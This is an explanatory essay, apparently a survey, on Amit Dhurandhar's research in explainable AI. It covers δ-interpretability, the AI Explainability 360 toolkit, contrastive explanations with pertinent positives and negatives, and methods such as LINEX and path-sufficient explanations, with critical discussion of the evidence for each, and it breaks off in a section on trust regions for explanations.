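# Amit Dhurandhar on what explanations can and cannot do for trustworthy AI

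## Explanations depend on who receives them and why

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many of the most accurate models work in ways that even specialists cannot follow, but the banks, hospitals and courts that use them have to justify the resulting decisions. Amit Dhurandhar has worked on this problem at IBM Research, where he started as a postdoctoral researcher in 2009. He later became a principal research scientist and the company's strategic lead for explainable AI, according to the biographical directory Marquis Who's Who (2024). He is known mainly for his work on contrastive explanations and for helping create AI Explainability 360, an open-source software toolkit. More recently he has helped adapt explanation methods to language models. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative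 Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, presents a way to score the parts of a text to find which ones led a model to its summary or answer. The positions in this work belong to groups, because nearly all of it has several authors, as many as twenty in some cases, and Dhurandhar is only sometimes the first.

Suppose a bank trains a neural network on past loans, and the network recommends refusing an applicant. The network is a black-box model, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because the bank keeps it secret. The bank could instead have used a directly interpretable model, such as three written rules about income and missed payments that anyone can read and apply by hand. If it keeps the network, it needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. One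 common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each item in the application influenced the result (LIME and SHAP are the usual methods). Another is a proxy model, such as a small decision tree that imitates the network and that people read in its place. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the network recommended refusal rather than approval.

Any post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, and researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately it represents what the model does. The system's stakeholders need explanations for different reasons. The loan applicant wants to get the loan next time, while the loan officer has to decide whether to overrule the system's recommendation. To decide well, the officer needs calibrated trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

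### Interpretable to whom

People who call a model interpretable usually mean that a human being can understand it. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, wanted something they could measure, so they defined interpretability relative to a target. The target can be a person, but it can also be a simple statistical model. A procedure is interpretable to that target if the information it conveys makes the target better at some task. Let e be the target's expected error on the task beforehand and e′ its expected error afterwards. The procedure is then δ-interpretable if

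e′ ≤ δ · e

A δ of 0.5 means that the information at least halved the error, and a δ closer to 0 is better. (The caption to the paper's diagram instead describes an improvement of at least a fraction δ, but in the formal inequality and the worked cases, smaller is better.) The target must remain the same kind of model. A linear model must stay linear, for example, so it can't use advice about how two features interact, even if the advice is true.

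Suppose a loan officer misjudges 20 of every 100 applications, studies an explanation of the bank's network, and then misjudges 15. The explanation is 0.75-interpretable for that officer, since 15 is 0.75 times 20. If a trainee is confused by the same explanation and goes from 20 mistakes to 24, δ is 1.2. *TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017), a longer treatment of the idea, compares the procedure to a teacher and the target to a student, whom a parent tests before and after the lesson. If the student gets worse, the teacher was "interpretable but bad". Because δ can exceed 1, almost any procedure is δ-interpretable for some δ, so the label is informative only when the value of δ is given.

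The 2017 paper works out δ for five cases, and the results vary widely. LIME gets 0.1 when compared with picking features at random, while defensive distillation gets 1.27, because it made a neural network a little less accurate in return for some robustness. The two cases with money at stake show modest gains. One comes from an earlier study that predicted people's medical costs from insurance claims. A simple linear model using 32 groups of diagnoses had an average error of 103.64% of mean spending, and a complex model using 264 categories had 96.52%. Adding 19 selected categories to the simple model brought its error down to 95.83%, slightly better than the complex one, for a δ of 0.925. This result depends on how the target class is defined, since a model with 19 extra inputs is the same kind of model only if any linear model will do. The target in the other case was a semiconductor engineer,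 whom the researchers showed at most four rules about what went wrong in production. The engineer noticed a problem with gas flows and fixed it, and the share of wafers outside specification fell from 20% to 19%, for a δ of 0.95.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tie interpretation to performance because, they argue, without such a requirement anything could pass as an explanation of anything else. In *TIP* they add that an outside observer may be unable to talk to the target, and so can detect that information got across only by a change in what the target does. They also found, in experiments with handwritten digits, that the most complex model is not always the best teacher for a simple one, which fits the idea that interpretability is a relation between two parties rather than a property of one.

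However, the definition does not distinguish understanding from deference, a difference a bank would care about. If the network in the invented loan example itself misjudges 15 applications in 100, an officer who merely copies it also goes from 20 mistakes to 15, and the explanation also gets a δ of 0.75. The δ also does not show whether the officer's trust is warranted in any particular case. It does not measure faithfulness either, so a false story about the network scores as well as a true one if it improves decisions equally. The problem is worse where no task measure exists, because Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using the expert's confidence in the method as the measure instead, and a reassuring falsehood would score very well on it.

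### A toolkit for different stakeholders

The 2017 paper ends by remarking that "all humans may not be equal relative to a task", but doesn't develop the idea. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), written by twenty IBM researchers including Dhurandhar, starts from that idea. In its examples, a doctor may want to see earlier patients with the same diagnosis, while an applicant refused a loan wants the main reasons and some idea of what would reverse the decision. Regulators need to understand the system as a whole to check that it complies with the law, and developers want to know where the model is more or less confident so that they can improve it.

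The group drew up a taxonomy, in the form of a small decision tree, to match explanation methods to needs. The tree separates static explanations from those that let the recipient ask for more, and explanations of the data from explanations of the model. An explanation of the model can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's overall behaviour. It can rely on a model that people can read directly or on a post-hoc method. Further branches separate explanations by similar cases from explanations by features. IBM released AI Explainability 360 in August 2019 with eight methods to fill these branches.

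| Method | What the recipient gets | Place in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| BRCG | A small set of rules for a yes-or-no prediction | Model, global, direct |
| GLRM | A weighted sum of rules | Model, global, direct |
| ProfWeight | A simple model, retrained with help from a neural network | Model, global, post-hoc |
| CEM | The features that suffice for a result, and the absent ones that would change it | Model, local, post-hoc |
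| CEM-MAF | The same for complex images, in terms of meaningful attributes | Model, local, post-hoc |
| ProtoDash | Representative or similar cases | Data; also model, local, post-hoc |
| TED | A prediction together with an explanation in people's own terms | Model, local, self-explaining |
| DIP-VAE | High-level features that may have a meaning | Data |

The interactive branch contained no methods, and some of the methods in other branches required data a bank may not have. TED learns from examples that come with explanations attached. Such data are rare, so the group wrote 25 rules about why employees leave a company and used them to generate 10,000 fictional staff records. Even directly interpretable models vary in how easy they are to understand, and the group concedes that a GLRM model with tens of rules takes real effort to read.

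Their web demonstration uses credit data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, and gives three people different explanations of the same kind of decision. The data scientist, who has to check that the model works properly before the bank deploys it, gets a global view through GLRM's rules. In another version of the example, an executive takes the data scientist's place and reads a proxy model. The loan officer gets similar past cases from ProtoDash. The customer, who wants to know the reason for the result, gets a contrastive explanation from CEM.

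The officer in the story is considering a credit application from a man named Robert. ProtoDash brings up three earlier customers, James, Danielle and Franklin, all of whom defaulted. To show where a past customer resembles Robert, the toolkit scores each feature as exp(−|x − x′| / σ), where x and x′ are the two people's values and σ is the feature's standard deviation. Identical values score 1, and values one standard deviation apart score about 0.37. All four had an inquiry on their credit file within the past month, and the officer decides it would be prudent to turn Robert down for now.

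The explanation has the right form for a loan officer, but it does little for calibrated trust. On the demonstration's scale from 0 to 1, James has a similarity to Robert of 0.690, while Danielle has only 0.114 and Franklin 0.108. The demonstration also describes ProtoDash as finding similar customers whose repayment record matches the model's prediction. An officer who sees only those cases does not see the people who resembled Robert and repaid, and those are the ones to look at before overruling the model.

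The toolkit also included two measures of an explanation's quality. The first, which it calls faithfulness, replaces each feature in turn with a neutral value, records the model's probability for its original answer, and correlates these probabilities with the explanation's importance scores. Faithfulness is this correlation with its sign reversed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an explanation gives income an importance of 0.6, missed payments 0.3 and length of credit history 0.1, and that neutralising them one at a time leaves the probability of refusal at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Faithfulness is then 0.99, because the features with higher scores did matter more. The second measure, monotonicity, starts with every feature at its neutral value and adds the supporting features back from least to most important, which should raise the probability at every step.

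Both measures depend on the user's choice of a neutral value. A blank pixel works for a grey-scale image, but it is hard to name an income that carries no information, and an income of zero certainly carries some. Both also compare the explanation with the model without involving the recipient. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation by people is usually the gold standard and offer their measures as substitutes. Still, it is odd that a toolkit built on the differences between recipients has no measure that involves them.

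### Who uses explanations, and for what

The claims for what explanations can do were broad from the beginning. Luss (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a talk by the IBM researcher Ronny Luss that shares its title with the toolkit paper, listed these purposes:

- simplification, as when people learn that a malware detector relies on the comments in the code and can write a simple rule to the same effect
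- debugging, with the example of a self-driving car that slowed down at a red light but would not stop
- finding confounders, that is, spurious correlations that the model has picked up
- checking that a system is fair
- wider adoption
- robustness, by checking that decisions rest on the correct features

Luss also identified what different groups want from explanations. Physicians, judges and loan officers want trust and confidence. Patients, defendants and loan applicants want to understand the factors in their case. Regulators want fairness, and system builders want better performance.

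In practice, the builders were the main audience. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. (It thanks Dhurandhar among many others, but he is not an author.) About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so described how their organisations had deployed them. The most common users in those organisations were machine learning engineers, who wanted to debug a model or check that it made sense. Of eight deployments listed in a table, five served engineers and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation, the kind that three of the toolkit's eight methods provide. Many organisations did, however, keep to simple models such as logistic regression,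 probably because people can interpret them.

Explanations therefore work well for debugging and finding confounders. One company had trained a model to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers, and heatmaps showed that it relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. Explanations work poorly for purposes that involve the people affected by a model. One firm that explains credit models for banks hoped to show its explanations to applicants eventually but had not done so. An insurance firm wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the method kept returning the same outliers for everybody. Other organisations worried about privacy or computation time, or found that explanations conflicted with their own experts' judgment and had those experts vet them first.

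The interviews date from 2019 or earlier, and most of the organisations that had deployed explanations belonged to one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI, so the sample is not random. The interviews are still relevant to the claim that explanations should suit their recipients. Companies agreed with that claim but mostly provided explanations to their own engineers, who were the easiest to serve.

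Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), including Dhurandhar, ran two surveys on what different recipients want from explanations, reported in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*. They collected 12 criteria for a good explanation from the literature and described six situations in which someone might want one: improving a model, assessing what it can do, making a decision with its help, adjusting how it works with one's own data, learning about a subject, and auditing. In the first survey, 35 XAI experts each rated the importance of every criterion in each situation, from 1 to 5, for one of five applications such as lending or medical diagnosis. In the second, 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets answered the same questions about an AI system for personal investment, without the model-improvement situation. These workers first had to pass a short training exercise on what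 the criteria meant.

The ratings shifted with the purpose of the explanation. Completeness, or covering everything the system takes into account, averaged 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for decision support. Ease of understanding averaged 3.60 for auditing and 4.24 for assessing a system's abilities. Among the experts, the interaction between situation and criterion was statistically significant (p = 0.038), while the type of application, such as lending or medicine, made no detectable difference.

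Yet many preferences were similar across groups and situations. Both groups ranked faithfulness first overall, at 4.30 and 4.38, and it averaged 4.10 even in the situation where it mattered least. Openness about the explanation's own limits, which Liao and colleagues call translucence, and an indication of how certain the model is ranked close behind. Novelty and compactness stayed near the bottom. The surveys support a milder claim than the toolkit paper's title does. Nearly everyone wants an explanation to be faithful and to make its limits clear, though people differ in what else they want from it. The toolkit's two measures cover neither translucence nor uncertainty, and Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure how well an explanation conveys uncertainty.

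Experts also sometimes misjudged what the public wanted. They rated personalisation 2.94 for adjusting a system, while crowd workers rated it 4.09. For decision support, experts rated interactivity highest, at 4.29, while workers gave it 3.81. The samples were small, so the exact figures deserve little weight, and the surveys recorded opinions about imagined situations. Someone who rates faithfulness at 4.38 may still prefer a smoother but less faithful explanation in a real situation, a possibility Liao and colleagues leave open when they call for experiments on actual behaviour.

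### The toolkit's record

In *AI Explainability 360*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) describe how their toolkit was used in its first two years. By then it had ten methods, after the addition of LIME and SHAP, and 26,218 downloads from the main Python package index. The LF AI & Data Foundation, an open-source body, had taken it on as an incubator project in September 2020. A large financial institution had used it to train a new data science team on questions such as which features drove a decision and what minimal change would alter it. The makers learned that the toolkit had inspired some of those questions, so the questions are weak evidence of independent demand. A financial regulator also came to them for advice on updating its rules.

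The clearest practical gain came at a chip maker whose engineers were comfortable with decision trees. The IBM group used ProfWeight to transfer information from an accurate neural network to a small tree, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The tree pointed to certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%, though there was no comparison line to rule out other causes. This is an example of δ-interpretability in which the target is a person and the result is measurable.

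The group also earned the highest score in the empirical evaluation of FICO's explainable machine learning challenge. Its entry, a BRCG model with two rules of three conditions each, reached 72% accuracy, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO gave data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and had them guess the predictions, then based 70% of each entry's score on the data scientists' accuracy and 30% on their speed. Dhurandhar and colleagues say this procedure closely matches their definition, which is true if the task is to guess the model's predictions. But the procedure didn't test whether the explanations help people make better lending decisions, and Liao and colleagues cite an experiment in which success at such guessing tests predicted little about success at real tasks. The winning model was also directly interpretable and needed no post-hoc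 explanation, which fits the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions should use such models.

When the toolkit was released in 2019, Arya and colleagues wrote of "fostering trust and confidence" in AI systems. Two years later they wrote of "calibrating appropriate trust and confidence". One of their cases shows why the difference matters. A large corporation had a model that sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with close to 95% accuracy, but people distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. Experts there judged about 80% of CEM's explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable, against 40% for an earlier approach that resembled LIME. The experts said the explanations showed that most of the mistakes were acceptable and helped them to trust the system. If those complaints did fall between two categories, more trust was warranted.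 But an explanation that makes an error look sensible can also raise trust where the system is wrong, and Arya and colleagues give no figures on whether the experts got better at telling the model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

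## Why Dhurandhar favours explanation by contrast

The explanations of misclassified complaints came from the contrastive explanations method (CEM), and the case for CEM starts from everyday speech. People might identify Steve as the tall man with long hair who doesn't wear glasses, because Bob is also tall and long-haired but does wear them. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) argue that people commonly mention such absences when they want to be accurate, and mention only the few that rule out the closest alternative. The Packt textbook chapter *Contrastive XAI* credits Dhurandhar with a similar example, in which a tripod is a table with a missing leg.

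Doctors already reason by contrast. In the 2018 paper's example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, which fit both flu and pneumonia. Because the patient has no sputum or chills, the doctor will most likely diagnose flu. Doctors call a symptom whose presence supports a diagnosis a pertinent positive, and one whose absence supports it a pertinent negative. For a classifier, a pertinent positive is a minimal set of features whose presence is enough for the classification. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of absent features that would change the classification if added.

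Feature attribution methods can also give negative scores, but these mark something in the input that counts against the model's answer, whereas the missing sputum counts in favour of flu. Dhurandhar and colleagues think that someone who asks why the model said flu mainly wants the evidence for flu. They also expect absences to help most when two classes are similar. Nobody needs a list of missing parts to tell a microwave from an airplane, and a full list would overwhelm the reader.

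### How the method works

CEM runs two searches on a trained classifier. Let x₀ be the input, s(x) the classifier's score for the class it originally chose, and r(x) the highest score among all the other classes. To find a pertinent negative, CEM looks for an addition δ that minimises

c · L_neg(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

where

L_neg(δ) = max{ s(x₀ + δ) − r(x₀ + δ), −κ }

L_neg pushes the input into another class, and κ sets the margin by which the new class has to outscore the original. In an example with invented scores, a classifier gives a patient 3 for flu and 2 for pneumonia, and κ is 0.5. The loss is the flu score minus the pneumonia score, but it can't fall below −0.5, so it starts at 1. Adding sputum changes the scores to 2.6 and 2.4, which lowers the loss to 0.2. Adding chills as well changes them to 2 and 3, a difference of −1, so the loss reaches its floor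 of −0.5. Making pneumonia more certain can't reduce the loss any further, so the other terms, which favour a small change, then guide the search.

Two of those terms measure the size of the change. The sum of absolute changes, ‖δ‖₁, drives minor changes to exactly zero, so that only a few features change. The sum of squares, ‖δ‖₂², heavily penalizes any single large change. The weight c balances the change of class against these penalties. The program starts with c at 0.1 and tries nine values, multiplying c by ten whenever a search fails to change the class.

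The last term keeps the result realistic. AE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress examples and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar-looking examples well but strange ones badly, so the term penalises strange results by measuring the gap between an example and its reconstruction. If no good autoencoder exists, γ is set to zero, which removes the term.

To find a pertinent positive, CEM lets δ stand for the part of the input that stays while everything else goes blank. It minimises

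c · L_pos(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

where

L_pos(δ) = max{ r(δ) − s(δ), −κ }

This loss preserves the class instead of changing it. The result is "sufficient" in a slightly odd sense, because CEM blanks every other feature. Cough, cold and fever can be enough for a diagnosis once blanking has removed sputum and chills, but a doctor who knows only those three symptoms still has to ask about sputum.

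The procedure is close to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes small changes to an input to fool a classifier, and Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge the influence. An attacker can both add and remove things, but CEM can only add when looking for a pertinent negative and can only delete when looking for a pertinent positive. This restriction lets people read the result as a statement about what is present and what is absent.

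### Tests on digits, invoices and brain scans

The group first explained a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Adding a small horizontal line at the top of one 3, for example, would have made it a 5. The researchers compared CEM's pictures with those from LIME and from LRP, a method that traces a score back to individual pixels, and preferred their own. They also found that the autoencoder made the pictures easier to read. Without it, a small piece of the tail was enough for the network to classify an image as a 2. The autoencoder produced a larger highlighted part that looked more like a 2, though the classifier was no more confident. The picture made without the autoencoder was arguably more informative, since it showed how little of the digit the network needed.

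In the procurement test, a neural network learned to predict whether a large corporation's approval team had labelled an invoice as low, medium or high risk, with 91.6% accuracy. Outside experts looked at 45 invoices, 15 from each risk level, and decided whether each explanation suited the classification. They accepted 90.3% of CEM's pertinent positives and 94.7% of its pertinent negatives. For LIME and LRP, whose positively scored features stood in for pertinent positives, the figures were 86.6% and 88.2%. With 45 invoices, CEM's lead over LIME is a difference of fewer than two. The pertinent negatives could not be compared, since the other methods don't produce any. One pertinent negative concerned a medium-risk invoice from a registered vendor for a risky commodity. According to CEM, the risk would have been high if the vendor had been on a list of forbidden parties, and the experts said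 the company would then most definitely have blocked the invoice.

The brain test used scans of 147 autistic and 146 other people. The neural network told them apart with about 61% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers, with help from experts, examined ten people, five of whom the neural network had classified as autistic. In four of those five, the pertinent positives were mostly connections involving the visual network. In all five, the pertinent negatives tended to involve the default mode network, a set of regions that is active at rest. The pattern was roughly reversed in the other five. These results agreed with earlier studies of autism. LRP picked out the visual network in only two of the first five. But the neural network was wrong about nearly four people in ten, so it has probably learned only part of what those studies describe, and a faithful explanation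 of it need not match them.

In tests on the models themselves, the pertinent positives alone always kept the original class on all three datasets, and adding the pertinent negatives always changed it. CEM keeps only explanations that pass this check, so a perfect score mostly means that the search works. The property is still useful because anyone with access to the model can confirm it by running the model again.

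### Later versions

CEM needed access to a network's internals because it searched by following gradients, which measure how the scores change as each input value changes. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement for tabular data. Its method estimates the gradients by changing the input slightly in random directions and measuring how the output changes, so it also works on decision trees and random forests.

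Some of the trees were small enough to read, so the group could compare the explanations with the real decision path. For over 80% of inputs in two datasets, the pertinent positives tended to match features near the top of the path, and the pertinent negatives tended to match features lower down. This is better evidence of faithfulness than an expert's approval. The group also asked a finance expert to judge explanations without knowing which method had produced them. The expert found 39 of 50 pertinent negatives for a decision tree reasonable, compared with 15 of the substitutes the researchers had built from LIME's scores. A neuroscientist who studies smell gave similar verdicts.

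Colour photographs raised a different problem, because brightening a pixel doesn't add anything a person would recognise. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (2020), Luss, Chen and colleagues, including Dhurandhar, redefined addition as introducing a concept such as makeup, a fringe or high cheekbones. They then surveyed 200 people on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk about explanations of a face classifier. People rated the contrastive explanations slightly more useful because of the pertinent negatives. However, these were given as text, while the other explanations were images that people had to interpret, and Luss and colleagues suspect that the directness of text helped. It is therefore unclear from the survey whether people preferred contrast or text.

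Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, again including Dhurandhar, built a method for text called CAT (*Let the CAT out of the bag*, 2022). It replaces, inserts or deletes a few words until the model classifies the text differently, then uses separate classifiers for 42 topics to report which ones the edit added or removed. CAT changed the class every time on 500 examples from each of four datasets. An older method, GYC, did so for 42% of news headlines. In two studies with 75 people in total, participants guessed a model's classification from an explanation. They did significantly better with CAT than with GYC, and a version of CAT without the topics also beat GYC. As in the FICO challenge, participants only had to guess the model's output.

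A language model that writes free text has no class to change. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, let the user choose a scoring function instead. It might measure how far a new answer contradicts the original one, or how much less helpful it is. If x₀ is the original prompt, CELL looks for an edited prompt x that solves

minimise f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ τ

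Here f counts the edits, g is the user's score and τ is the threshold for counting as a contrast. CELL hides pieces of the prompt, has another model fill the gaps, sends the new prompts to the language model and scores the answers. It continues from the most promising edits until it finds a contrast or reaches a fixed limit on queries. In one example, a model that had called political trends complex gave a contradictory answer when the prompt asked about conservatism rather than right-wing conservatism.

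For one Llama model, CELL found contradicting answers for 75% to 85% of 500 prompts, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's answers. The comparison method used a language model to rewrite the prompt to provoke a contradiction, and it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. The comparison favours CELL, because CELL can try many edits and uses a contradiction classifier to choose among them, and a classifier of the same kind then judged the results. Some contrasts may also be due to chance, since a model that answers with some randomness can contradict itself even when the prompt stays the same. In a separate test, Luss and colleagues report success rates from 58% to 79% for contradiction. No people judged the explanations in either test.

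### Contrast with what a person expected

The claim that people explain by contrast has good support. Luss, Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 250 works in social science and philosophy that put contrast among the most important features of human explanation. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same literature. Someone who asks "why P?" often means "why P rather than Q?", where Q is what they expected. Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil.

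A pertinent negative has a foil too, but it comes from the model. CEM uses whichever other class takes the smallest change to reach. If a doctor suspects bronchitis and the nearest class is pneumonia, the explanation compares flu with pneumonia, when the doctor wanted to know why the model chose flu over bronchitis. This matters less for a yes-or-no decision such as a loan, where there is only one alternative. A pertinent negative also changes the case, for example by adding sputum to the patient's symptoms, while the doctor wants to compare two diagnoses of the patient as he or she is.

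Buçinca and colleagues tested contrasts with a foil that people were likely to have in mind. They had 628 online participants choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. For one of the fictional people, Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggested pilates. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, while the contrastive one pointed out that many people would choose resistance training and explained why pilates is better for flexibility. To predict the foil, the researchers trained a separate model on the choices of other lay people.

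| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct answers alone afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own earlier answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted human answer | 47% |

These figures adjust for each participant's initial performance. The gain from 39% to 47% was statistically significant (p = 0.02), with a modest effect size of 0.35 standard deviations. The contrast with a random alternative did barely better than the ordinary explanation, which suggests that the choice of foil matters more than the contrastive form. The evidence for this is weaker, though, because the difference between random and predicted foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

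The contrasts did not help participants calibrate their trust in the AI. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw the ordinary explanation or the predicted contrast. This may be partly due to the design, since in those cases the foil was an even worse choice than the AI's suggestion. The experiment also covered a single task and measured only immediate learning.

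The study supports Dhurandhar's starting point more than it supports CEM. Its participants learned about exercise, and the AI was a simulation with a preset error rate, so the study couldn't show whether contrasts help people understand a real model.

### What a pertinent negative establishes

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, argue that computing a pertinent negative amounts to computing a counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. They write the search as

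minimise ‖δ‖₁ subject to h(x₀ + δ) = y′

where h is the classifier and y′ is a class other than the original one. Calling the changed input x′ turns this into the standard counterfactual problem, for which efficient methods already exist. But their version lets δ take things away as well as add them. Under CEM's own rules, a pertinent negative is a counterfactual that may only add. The method's distinctive claim about absence therefore depends entirely on what counts as adding.

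Deciding which value counts as absent is easy for images, where it is a black pixel, and hard for loan data, as with the neutral values in the toolkit's quality measures. In the 2019 version, Dhurandhar and colleagues would ideally have users say which value of each feature means "nothing to report". Otherwise, they use the median for numbers and the most common value for categories, and "adding" means moving further from these values. In their example from German credit data, the model would have accepted a refused applicant if the applicant had had more money in a current account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants. The method therefore counts having no dependants as an addition, which is an odd way to describe it.

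The baseline can also leave the other half of the explanation empty. Artelt and Hammer point out that if the model assigns the same class to the original input and to one with every feature switched off, the sparsest pertinent positive contains no features. For instance, if the baseline is a typical applicant and a bank's model approves that applicant, the sparsest pertinent positive is empty for every approval. Artelt and Hammer suggest giving only the pertinent negative in such cases, or requiring the pertinent positive to keep some features.

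Even with a fixed baseline, one decision can have several valid contrasts. Chemmengath and colleagues describe a classifier that filed the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says" under science and technology. Changing "technologies" to "jobs" moves it to business, and so does inserting "investment" after "time". They prefer the change to "jobs", which they find more intuitive, and admit that their search may miss the smallest edit. The contrast also depends on the method's settings. Luss and colleagues turned a young smiling man into an old smiling woman by adding makeup, a fringe and a second hair colour. When they penalised the number of added attributes instead, a single addition turned the same face into a young man who wasn't smiling. Artelt and Hammer warn that CEM's results can be sensitive to such settings. For simpler models they can often guarantee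 a single best answer, but only for a chosen measure of how large a change is.

A pertinent negative is therefore one true statement about what the model would do with a slightly different input. Calling it the reason for the decision claims more than that, because whoever sets the weights helps choose which reason appears.

The evidence about human explanation doesn't close that gap, because it isn't about how classifiers work. Dhurandhar and colleagues call CEM's explanations "arguably similar to those of humans", but the resemblance is in their form. The network only computes a score for each class and doesn't have to compare Steve with Bob. A contrast can be most useful when it doesn't look like a human explanation. In one of CAT's examples, a headline reported that the owner of Kazaa, a file-sharing service, had cheered a decision on file-swapping. Replacing "File" with "Salary" changed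 the model's classification from science and technology to sport, and Chemmengath and colleagues concluded that the model was treating Kazaa as a sports team.

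## Where post-hoc explanations fail and how the failure can be measured

A feature attribution is harder to check than a pertinent negative because it describes the model's behaviour across a whole neighbourhood of inputs. LIME, for example, creates many randomly altered versions of an applicant's details, runs the model on each and fits a linear formula to the scores. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Dhurandhar's papers describe several ways this can go wrong and treat each as a fault to measure and reduce.

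### Where to sample

Suppose a bank's model raises an applicant's score with income up to $50,000 but not beyond that. For someone who earns $48,000, a line fitted to a wide sample of incomes covers both the rising and flat stretches and describes neither accurately. In a very narrow sample, the incomes barely differ, so the fitted line can change from one run to the next. In *Is this the Right Neighborhood?*, Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and Shanmugam (2022) note that the correct width is difficult to know, especially for a neural network made up of many linear pieces. Their method chooses the samples adaptively. On real data, it needed significantly fewer queries than competing methods and stayed faithful and stable across different widths. They also warn that a stable explanation may still misrepresent the model.

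That warning applies to their next remedy, LINEX. A bank that relies on LIME might advise one refused applicant to earn more and another, with a very similar profile, to earn less. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and introduces LINEX to prevent it. LINEX resamples LIME's neighbourhood to make several versions of it, fits a formula to each and adds the formulas together, with a cap on each one's contribution. The group treats this as a game in which each version's formula is adjusted to bring the total closer to that version's best fit. For two versions, under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a feature's final coefficient is zero if the versions disagree about its sign, and otherwise is whichever of the two coefficients is closer to zero. Coefficients of 0.4 and −0.3 for income would therefore give 0, where an average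 would give 0.05, and 0.4 and 0.1 would give 0.1 rather than 0.25.

On a standard dataset of iris flowers, the average difference between the explanations of neighbouring flowers was 0.319 with LIME and 0.044 with LINEX. It was 0.219 with MeLIME, which generates realistic neighbours, so unrealistic samples were not the main cause of the instability there. Across five datasets and several measures, LINEX was significantly better than the other methods in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in 5.

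Some of those losses were in faithfulness. On pictures of clothing, MeLIME's formulas missed the model's output by 0.001 on average and LINEX's by 0.100. Dhurandhar and colleagues reply that LINEX still picks out the salient parts of the picture, but that is a claim about what people find relevant, and the model may be using something else. The same doubt applies to their test at a large financial institution, where experts thought LINEX's explanations of a fraud detector made sense in 913 of 1,000 cases. LIME often gave one country-risk index the opposite sign from the one the experts expected, but LIME was right if the detector had learned that sign.

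LINEX's caution suits some recipients better than others. An applicant is better off without advice about income if the model treats income in opposite ways for nearly identical people. A developer or regulator would want to know about that reversal, but LINEX shows only a zero for income.

### Explanations too short to be useful

A pertinent positive can be so small that it reveals little about the model. It can also change erratically. Luss and Dhurandhar (2021), in *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations* (later retitled *When Stability meets Sufficiency*), found that asking CEM for a shorter explanation sometimes produced a longer one with different features. Their alternative starts from the whole input and removes a little at a time, producing a series of shrinking explanations. Each explanation may keep only features from the one before it and must preserve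 the classification.

In one of Luss and Dhurandhar's examples, a neural network classified a newsgroup post under Christianity when it belonged under medicine. The post was about a Civil War soldier shot in the groin. CEM's list included "bullet", "teacher", "war" and "pregnant", which is hard to make sense of. The last step of the path kept "pregnant", "woman" and "young" along with some medical terms, and they suggest that the network had connected the post with abortion. That is plausible, but a list of words can't confirm it. For another post, a rival method that deletes words one at a time deleted all of them without changing the answer, which means that this network classifies an empty document under cars. In their user study with handwritten digits, many participants could tell from the paths which model had made a given prediction.

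A better search can't always help, however. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) examines tasks such as predicting from a molecule's structure whether it is toxic or active against HIV, and finds that some datasets don't allow highly sufficient explanations even on ordinary data. For instance, if one molecule occurs whole inside another of a different class, no fragment of the smaller one can guarantee its class.

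### How far an explanation holds

An explanation computed for one applicant may or may not hold for the next. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, set out to measure how far it can go. They take an explanation from LIME, SHAP or some other method as given, and they need only to be able to query the model. The fidelity of the explanation at an input x is

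fidelity(x) = 1 − |g(x) − e(x)|

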